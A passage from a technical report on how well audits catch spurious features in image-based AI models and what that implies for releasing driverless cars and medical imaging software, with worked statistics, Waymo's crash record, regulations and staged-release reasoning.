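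Separating the data used for discovery from the data used for validation prevents this problem. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) did this for text classifiers. A language model read training examples without their labels and proposed patterns, such as the presence of a certain word, each written as a short program that could check any text. The researchers kept only the patterns that predicted a label in the discovery data and again in the validation data. They then edited sentences to remove a pattern without changing the meaning, and measured the effect on the classifier.

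Ravuru and Srivastava found that the classifier BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns that passed the data checks for a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and RoBERTa relied on six. On a sentiment task, the classifier relied on none. They can't give a detection rate because nobody knows how many other patterns the classifiers used. Their procedure is still good for trials. Auditors should set every threshold on practice networks and then score the method once on new ones.

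### What a perfect score proves

The reasoning behind the rule of three also gives a lower limit on a detection rate R. If an audit finds all 20 planted features in a trial, the limit follows from

R^20 = 0.05, so R = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86.

The trial therefore shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is above 86%. With one miss, the lower limit falls to 78%. The number of planted features needed to support a higher claim, if the audit misses none, is ln 0.05 / ln R, rounded up:

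| Claimed detection rate | Planted features, with no misses |
|---|---|
| Above 86% | 20 |
| Above 90% | 29 |
| Above 95% | 59 |
| Above 99% | 299 |

Of the trials described above, only TrojAI had at least 299 planted features. Two contest entries found all four triggers, but that shows only that their detection rates are above 47%. The calculation also applies only to features like those in the trial, so finding 299 pasted objects would not show how often an audit catches blur.

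### Combining methods

Auditors seldom rely on one method. Suppose slice discovery catches 60% of spurious features and a search with edited images catches 50%. If their misses are independent, the share that both miss is

0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20,

so together they catch 80%. But some features are hard for every method. Suppose half the features are easy, with rates of 90% and 80%, and half are hard, with rates of 30% and 20%. The methods still average 60% and 50%, but now they both miss

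½ × (0.10 × 0.20) + ½ × (0.70 × 0.80) = 0.01 + 0.28 = 0.29.

Together, the two methods catch only 71% of the spurious features, and nearly all the features they miss are hard ones. The better method alone misses 40%, so adding the other catches another 11% of the total.

Combining methods can catch more spurious features, but it also produces more false alarms. In the contest, Prototype Generation missed only the potted plant and FEUD missed only the carrot, so together they found all four triggers. They also made two wrong guesses, a Christmas tree and a basket, which an auditor would have had to test. If two methods each raise a false alarm on 10% of clean models and their errors are independent, together they would raise one on 19%.

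In TrojAI, the average correlation between two detection programs' confidence scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the round and the set of networks. This overstates how often the programs missed the same backdoors, since two accurate programs also agree when both are right. Still, combining programs gave mixed results. The researchers fitted two kinds of combined detector to the test set, and in each of nine rounds at least one of the two beat every individual program on that set. On the holdout set, at least one did so in only five rounds.

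Combinations of programs worked better when the programs came from different teams, at least in the two rounds the researchers checked. An auditor should likewise combine methods that fail for different reasons. For example, two kinds of saliency map are likely to miss the same blur, but a classifier trained on the scanner data stored with the images might catch the blur if one make of scanner causes it.

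### Estimating what two auditors missed

Two auditors who work separately can estimate how many features both missed, even without an answer key. Ecologists use the same method to count animals by catching, marking and recapturing them. Suppose Auditor A confirms 12 spurious features and Auditor B confirms 10, with 8 in common. B found 8 of A's 12 features, or two thirds. If B also found two thirds of all the features, the total is

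12 × 10 / 8 = 15.

Together the auditors found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14, so this suggests that they missed one.

The estimate is too low if some features are hard for both auditors to find. Suppose a model has 20 spurious features, ten easy to find and ten hard, and the auditors have the detection rates from the last example. On average, A finds 9 easy features and 3 hard ones, B finds 8 easy features and 2 hard ones, and about 7.2 of the easy features and 0.6 of the hard ones are found by both. The totals are the same as before, with 12 for A, 10 for B and about 8 in common, so the estimate is still that the auditors missed one feature, when they actually missed six.

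A feature that neither auditor could find, such as a trace of the scanner that people can't see, doesn't affect the calculation. A reviewer should therefore read 15 as a minimum. The auditors must also work from separate lists of suspects and agree afterwards on which findings match, since one may write "tube" and the other "drain". If they deliberately search for different things, they will have few findings in common and the estimate will be too high.

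### Why planted features may be easier to find

Casper and colleagues warn that planting a feature tends to create an unusually strong link between a trigger and an output, so real faults may be harder to find. The planted features in the audio and sensor trials also appeared in every training example of the affected class. In a hospital archive, a heart-monitor cable might be present in 70% of cases of a disease and much less often in other cases, and the model might use it only when the lung is hard to read.

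Researchers also tend to plant features that people can recognise and name, since otherwise they couldn't score the answers. A fork that makes a model label a photograph "cicada" is obviously wrong, whereas a cable on a patient with heart disease looks reasonable. Participants in a trial also know there is probably something to find. In the user study of explanations, people who were not warned of a fault did not conclusively reject the faulty models.

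Natural spurious features are easier to find than planted ones in one respect. The ImageNet triggers were rare in the training data, and the search methods had no images that contained them. A natural spurious feature must be common enough in the archive for the model to learn it, so an auditor can look for it in the images and the data stored with them. This advantage probably doesn't make up for natural features' weaker and less obvious links, but no study has compared the two kinds directly.

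### A range for each kind of feature

The last column of this table is a judgement of what share of spurious features a careful audit would catch if it combined the methods in this report. No trial has measured this share.

| Kind of feature | What trials have measured | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Named and visible, such as a drain on the list | Concept tests flagged a planted tag and a planted stripe | 85–95% |
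| Unnamed and visible, such as a cable nobody listed | 42% in the ImageNet survey, styles included; 75% in the contest | 40–70% |
| Diffuse or invisible, such as blur or scanner noise | None of four style triggers found | 0–20% |

The range for named features is high because an auditor can edit the feature directly. It is below 100% because the edit may be poor, the feature may matter only in combination with another, or its effect may be too small to detect. In a test on 400 X-rays, for example, an effect of one percentage point would usually be indistinguishable from noise.

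For unnamed visible features, the lower end of the range is close to the survey result and to Domino's 36% for finding weak groups of images. The upper end is slightly below the contest result because the contest winners had a clean network for comparison.

The lowest range applies only if nothing in the stored data points to the feature. If the scanner's make is recorded, the auditor has a specific feature to check and is much more likely to catch it.

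The overall rate depends on the mix of features, which nobody has measured. If a model relied on 20 spurious features, of which 8 were named and visible, 8 unnamed and visible, and 4 diffuse, these ranges imply that an audit would catch 10 to 14 of them (50–70%). If 4 were named, 8 unnamed and 8 diffuse, it would catch about 7 to 11 (33–55%).

The chance of finding every spurious feature in a model is lower still. If a model relies on three unnamed visible features and the audit has an independent 60% chance of catching each, it will catch all three only 22% of the time.

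## What to require before release when errors kill

An audit that catches 70% of a model's spurious features leaves the other 30% in the released system. To judge whether that is acceptable, a reviewer has to estimate how many deaths the remaining features would cause.

### From missed features to deaths per mile

Suppose a driving model recognises stopped cars partly by their lit brake lights. Once in 100,000 miles it meets a stopped car with no lights on. In 20% of those cases it fails to brake in time, and 5% of the failures kill someone. These figures are invented, but the same calculation works with any others:

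deaths per mile = 1/100,000 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 1/10,000,000

That is 10 deaths per 100 million miles. The latest official US rate, for January to June 2026, is 1.02, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (*Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*). A single missed feature would therefore add deaths at almost ten times the present rate.

If the model has three such features, the audit has a detection rate of R, and the developers fully repair everything it finds, the expected addition per 100 million miles is

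3 × 10 × (1 − R).

At a detection rate of 70%, this adds 9 deaths. At 95%, the top of the estimated range for visible features already on the auditor's list, it adds 1.5, which is still more than the entire current rate. Keeping the addition under 0.1 requires a detection rate above 1 − 0.1/30, or about 99.7%. Proving that rate with 95% confidence would require planting 898 features and detecting every one, whereas Casper and colleagues planted 16 in their ImageNet network.

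The expected addition of 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles is an average over two outcomes. At a detection rate of 99.7%, there is a 99% chance that the audit catches all three features and a 1% chance that it misses at least one, which adds 10 deaths per 100 million miles. Every car in the fleet runs the same model, so a miss affects all of them. If that happened, a million cars that each drive 10,000 miles a year would kill an extra 1,000 people a year.

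Repairs can also fail to remove the features an audit finds. If repairs prevent a share F of the deaths from each feature found, the number of added deaths per 100 million miles is 30 × (1 − R × F). Even after a perfect audit, 3 added deaths would remain if repairs were 90% effective, and many of the repairs that Delzer and Bender tested were much less effective than that.

### Which assumption matters most

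This table changes one assumption at a time. The second column shows how many deaths per 100 million miles the features would add without an audit, and the last two show what it would take to keep that number under 0.1.

| Change | Added deaths, no audit | Detection rate needed | Planted features to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 99.67% | 898 |
| Conflict once in 10,000 miles | 300 | 99.97% | 8,986 |
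| Conflict once in 1 million miles | 3 | 96.7% | 89 |
| Conflict once in 10 million miles | 0.3 | 66.7% | 8 |
| Model fails in every conflict | 150 | 99.93% | 4,493 |
| 0.5% of failures kill | 3 | 96.7% | 89 |
| Ten features | 100 | 99.9% | 2,995 |

The factors multiply, so a tenfold error in any of them has the same effect, but some estimates can be much further off than others. The model can't fail in more than 100% of conflicts, so correcting the estimated failure rate can raise the result at most fivefold. The conflict rate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, because it depends on where and when the car drives and can't be determined from the training data. Developers should therefore put the most effort into estimating the conflict rate. They can also change it more easily than the other factors, by restricting where the system operates.

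Deaths per mile don't show how hard a fault is to detect in road testing. The brake-light feature makes the model fail once in 500,000 miles, so 1.5 million miles of supervised driving would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one failure. Suppose another feature causes a conflict only once in 10 million miles, but the model fails every time and half the failures kill someone. That feature would add 5 deaths per 100 million miles, half as many as the brake-light feature, but it would take 30 million miles of driving to have the same chance of seeing a failure. An audit is most useful when it finds features like this, which rarely cause failures but often kill when they do.

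Once an auditor has named a feature, testing it takes far less work than driving until it causes a crash. To keep the brake-light feature's addition under 0.1, the model must fail in fewer than 0.2% of conflicts. About 1,500 conflict scenes without a failure would establish that, by the rule of three. A car would have to drive 150 million miles to meet 1,500 unlit stopped cars by chance, but a developer can stage them on a test track, simulate them or erase the lights from recorded scenes. These scenes must be varied and realistic enough to stand in for real ones.

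### Why testing alone falls short

Engineers recognised the limits of testing long before driverless cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose chance of failing during a 10-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement runs for an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years.

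They also considered whether engineers could fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. Using data from an earlier experiment with six programs, they estimated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much confidence a perfect test record should give. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the program, the chance that it runs for a further time t after running for a time t₀ without failure is

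t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A million miles without a failure gives a driving system an even chance of completing another million without one, and a 9% chance of completing another ten million.

Fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most frequent failures show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Spurious features probably follow the same pattern, so test drives will expose the ones that cause frequent conflicts and leave the rest in the system when it is released to the public.

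Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* that demonstrating a self-driving car's reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. Their smallest figure comes from the rule of three. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that it would take 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car kills no more than 1.09 people per 100 million miles, the US rate Kalra and Paddock used. At the latest rate of 1.02 it would take 294 million miles, and showing a rate below 0.1 would take 3 billion.

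Measuring a death rate to within 20% takes even more driving. It requires about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 400 years. A post on a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that the fleet could be larger, since 100,000 cars driven one hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years.

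The objection has some merit because the target for cars is much less strict than the one for aircraft. At 25 miles per hour, the death rate with human drivers is about 2.6 in 10 million hours, roughly 2,500 times the failure rate that Butler and Finelli considered. Developers can measure a rate that high with a large enough fleet. But Kalra and Paddock asked what developers can demonstrate before they release a car to consumers, and running 100,000 cars on public roads is not really a test before release.

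### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, a difference of 55 crashes, which implies about 3 happened where 58 were expected.

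These are the company's own figures, but independent researchers have also found a large reduction. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. For crashes that a person would typically report to the police, Waymo's rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

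The record is good enough to rule out some spurious features. If Waymo's cars had relied on the brake-light feature throughout, at the invented rates above, they would have failed about 540 times and killed about 27 people. The fleet had only about three serious crashes of any cause, so it can't have had a fault that frequent and deadly for most of those miles.

But a feature that added 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles would have caused only 0.27 expected deaths in the whole record, too few to detect. Three serious crashes are compatible with a true rate of up to 2.9 per 100 million miles. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes alone.

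The record also can't include conflicts that don't occur where the cars drive. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets, because Waymo has few freeway miles so far, and its cities get no appreciable snow. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). A model that recognises lanes by their painted edges could do well in Phoenix for years and fail during the first snowfall in another city.

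Another objection is that Waymo's cars have fewer people in them to injure, because nearly half of their miles in California are driven without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%. This is a good answer for the overall reduction in crashes, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction in serious injuries is due to empty seats.

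New software is a bigger problem. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, since splitting them would leave too few for each comparison. Suppose its latest release had introduced the brake-light feature and had driven 5 million miles. We would expect ten failures and 0.5 deaths, which would barely change an average over 271 million miles. The earlier miles still provide some evidence about the new release if it resembles the old ones, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers have no convincing way to measure such similarity. They also warn that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can increase the failure rate. This warning applies especially to retraining a perception model, which can change the model's behaviour on scenes unrelated to the reason for retraining.

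Other developers can't use Waymo's record as evidence for their own systems, and most don't publish one of their own. IIHS notes that US companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and that Waymo is the only one to provide its driverless mileage voluntarily. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types. This requires no mileage and covers every company that files reports, but it can't show how often any company's cars crash.

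Even Waymo's record covers the whole vehicle, including its several kinds of sensor and the staff who help it remotely. The cameras' model could rely on a spurious feature and cause errors that the other parts usually compensate for. The record is reassuring while those parts stay the same, but a developer who removes a sensor can no longer rely on it.

### Written evidence and a stop rule

Since neither an audit nor a test drive can prove the absence of spurious features, a reviewer should ask for specific evidence on each suspect. The file for the brake lights might look like this, with invented results:

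| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Feature | Lit brake lights on a stopped car |
| Conflict | A stopped car in the lane with no lights on |
| Conflict rate | Once in 100,000 miles, from recordings in the planned area |
| Reliance before repair | Erasing the lights hid the car from the model in 31 of 400 scenes; a control edit did so in 2 |
| Result after repair | No failure in 1,500 new conflict scenes |
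| Upper limit on added deaths | 0.1 per 100 million miles |
| Not tested | Motorcycles; heavy rain |

The conflict rate belongs in the file because a test result means little without it. Suppose another conflict, such as a pedestrian far from any crossing, requires the car to react once in 1,000 miles. The model passes 3,000 such scenes without a failure, so its failure rate is probably below 0.1%. If 5% of failures kill, there could still be up to 5 deaths per 100 million miles. Lowering that limit to 0.1 would take 150,000 failure-free scenes. The test has to count scenes rather than camera frames because a car that misses a pedestrian in one frame may see the same pedestrian in the next.

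The limits for different suspected spurious features also add up. If twenty features each have an upper limit of 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, the total is 2, about twice the human rate. All twenty are unlikely to be at their limits, but the developer should still set one allowance for the whole system and divide it among the features, giving more to those that are hard to test.

A stop rule defines which results will block the release. The developer should write it before the final tests so that the results don't influence it. It could require the team to hold the release if any confirmed spurious feature exceeds its share of the allowance, or to search again if the last round of auditing found another dangerous feature. Someone outside the product team should have the authority to enforce it.

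A developer's record of successful audits gives only limited assurance about the next release. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if we start with no opinion about the success rate and then see n successes in n attempts, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten good releases in a row therefore give a 92% chance that the eleventh is good, which is far too low for a system that will drive billions of miles.

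### Limiting the harm from what the audit missed

**Narrower operating conditions.** If nine in ten conflicts with unlit cars happen on fast roads at night, keeping the system off those roads at night cuts the added deaths from 10 to about 1 per 100 million miles. The car must reliably detect when it is leaving its permitted conditions. A clock and a map are better for this than a camera model that recognises night or fog, which could rely on a shortcut of its own. Restrictions don't help when the product exists to handle the conflict cases, such as patients without a chest drain.

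**Independent sensors.** If a radar detects the stopped car in 90% of the cases in which the camera model fails, the added deaths also fall from 10 to 1. If it detects the car in only half of those cases, the deaths fall to 5. The developer has to measure this detection rate in the conflict scenes, because sensors, like audit methods, may fail on the same cases. Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini, warned against assuming that even separately written programs fail independently.

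Sensors can share a fault in less obvious ways. Radar software often discards stationary objects so that the car doesn't brake for signs and bridges, which makes it weakest on the stopped cars that the camera model also misses. A lidar network trained on labels that people drew on camera images can miss the same objects the labelers missed. And a single network that receives data from all the sensors may learn to ignore the radar, because the brake lights alone predicted the right answer in training.

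**Human review.** A radiologist who reads an X-ray before seeing the software's output provides a second, mostly independent opinion. One who sees "no collapsed lung" first may look less carefully. If the software only moves suspected collapses to the front of the queue, a miss delays the diagnosis, but a doctor still reads the image. If it removes "normal" images from the queue, a doctor may never read them.

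Supervising a car is harder, because the person may have only a second or two to react. IIHS says the monotony of supervision can tire drivers' attention, and that many drivers trust partial automation too much. A developer should measure how often supervising drivers catch failures in conflict scenes before assuming they will catch most of them.

In a **silent trial**, the software runs on live cases but nobody acts on its output. This can expose unexpected failures without harming anyone. For a collapsed-lung detector, the team would compare the output with the doctors' eventual diagnosis and count collapses without a chest drain separately. If ten hospitals each saw two patients with undrained collapses a week, collecting 300 would take 15 weeks. A car can also record what the software would have done while a person drives. This can show that the software would not have braked, but not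 how it would have handled situations created by its own earlier decisions.

A staged release should begin with few enough miles that a serious fault kills few people before anyone notices it. For the brake-light feature, 1.5 million miles would probably expose a failure. The expected number of deaths over that distance would be 0.15 if nobody supervised the cars and lower if trained drivers did. In July 2026, for example, Waymo announced driverless operation in four new cities, at first only for employees, and began testing its system in a new type of vehicle with a specialist on board. Developers should release retrained perception software in a similar way, even in a city where the previous version has driven for years.

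The developer should record miles, failures and near misses for each software version, and keep the sensor data so that investigators can rerun a failure with one feature changed. It should also monitor how often the spurious feature and the correct answer conflict. For example, if a hospital starts to leave small lung collapses undrained, a model that relies on chest drains will miss more of them, even though the software hasn't changed.

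A system and its previous version may rely on the same spurious feature if both were trained on the same archive. Developers often plan to return to the previous version if something goes wrong, but this may not fix the problem. The recall plan should therefore include a way to restrict the system or switch it off, and name the person who can order this at any hour.

### What regulators and standards ask for

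| Rule or standard | Status | Closest demand to a search for spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Device review is mandatory; guidance on AI is not binding | Test results for subgroups, and attention to confounding factors |
| US vehicle safety standards | Mandatory; manufacturers certify their own vehicles | No general test of what a driving model relies on |
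| EU AI Act | Mandatory, but its duties for AI in products do not yet apply | Examination of data for biases that could affect health and safety |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | A search for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour in a car with no defect |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Safety requirements and evidence for AI in vehicles, including its data |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | A safety case that covers machine learning and its training data |

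A reviewer could use almost any of these to ask about spurious features, but none sets a minimum detection rate or requires a trial with planted features, so a developer could comply without knowing what share of spurious features its audit catches.

The FDA reviews most AI imaging software by comparing it with a similar device already on the market. In 2021, it issued principles for good machine-learning practice with the Canadian and British regulators. Under these principles, tests should consider potential confounding factors, and the chest drain fits that description well. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends reporting performance by subgroup. Developers could therefore submit a table comparing results with and without drains, but the table would not include a feature that nobody suspected. The FDA can also approve planned software changes in advance, along with the tests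 each change must pass, and developers could include a retest for every known spurious feature.

US carmakers don't need government approval before they sell a vehicle. They certify that it meets federal standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, can investigate afterwards and order a recall. On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into the process and data behind Tesla's certification (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The inquiry concerns which federal standards apply to the car and whether it meets them, so it won't necessarily examine what the car's perception model relies on.

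The EU AI Act will require risk management, data checks, human oversight and robustness for high-risk systems, which include much medical imaging software. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2027 as the start date for these duties for AI in regulated products, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2, 2028. Most of the duties don't apply directly to cars, which fall under separate EU vehicle-approval law.

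For driving, ISO 21448 is the standard closest to this problem. It covers hazards that arise when every component works as designed but the design is inadequate, and it calls for developers to reduce both known and unknown dangerous scenarios. An unlit stopped car that the model fails to detect is such a scenario. UL 4600 calls for a structured argument that an autonomous product is safe, with evidence that an independent assessor can challenge. The evidence file for each suspect feature and the results of any planted-feature trial would fit well in that argument.

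*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-critical electronics, recommends statistical testing but recognises that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

### The cost of waiting

Release requirements can also cause deaths if they keep a safer system off the road. Suppose a driverless system without the brake-light feature would cause 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.02 for human drivers, and would drive a billion miles a year. Each year of delay would then mean 5.2 more deaths. A developer who waited for proof of a 99.7% detection rate might wait indefinitely. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled this choice and found that releasing a system only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for a much better one.

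The argument depends on how likely a serious fault is. Let q be the probability that the system contains the brake-light feature. If nobody noticed the fault for a year, it would cost 100 lives, so the expected benefit of releasing the system is

5.2 − 100q lives a year.

This is negative if q is above 5.2%. Estimated detection rates for unnamed visible features are between 40% and 70%, so few developers could honestly claim that their q is below 5.2%.

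If good monitoring during a staged release exposes the fault within 1.5 million miles, the fault causes about 0.15 deaths instead of 100, and even a fairly high q no longer justifies a long delay. The rarer, more lethal feature would take 30 million miles to expose and cause about 1.5 deaths. So a developer with a credible plan for staged release and recall can reasonably launch with less certainty than one who intends to update every car overnight.

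The calculation also assumes that the system is otherwise safer than human drivers. Waymo has evidence for that from years of operation, but a new developer has only a forecast. Comparing expected deaths also doesn't settle who should bear the risk. A staged release may save other people, but a pedestrian killed by a known but untested fault never agreed to take part in it.

Most of the audit can run while the developers are still building the system, so it need not delay release. Testing a specific suspected feature on 1,500 staged scenes may take weeks, and at 5.2 lives a year, a four-week delay would lose 0.4 lives. If there were a 10% chance that the brake-light feature had survived the repair, and monitoring would take 50 million miles to trace the crashes to it, skipping the test would lose an expected 0.5 lives. The test is therefore only just worth the delay. Starting it four weeks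 earlier would have avoided the delay and made the test clearly worthwhile.

In medicine, the comparison depends on who would otherwise read the image. If a radiologist reads every X-ray within the hour, a hospital loses little by waiting for a silent trial. In a clinic where nobody would look until morning, a model that misses 40% of undrained collapsed lungs would still find the other 60% sooner. Using it would be safe only if staff called a doctor after a "collapse" result and never sent a patient home because of a "no collapse" result.
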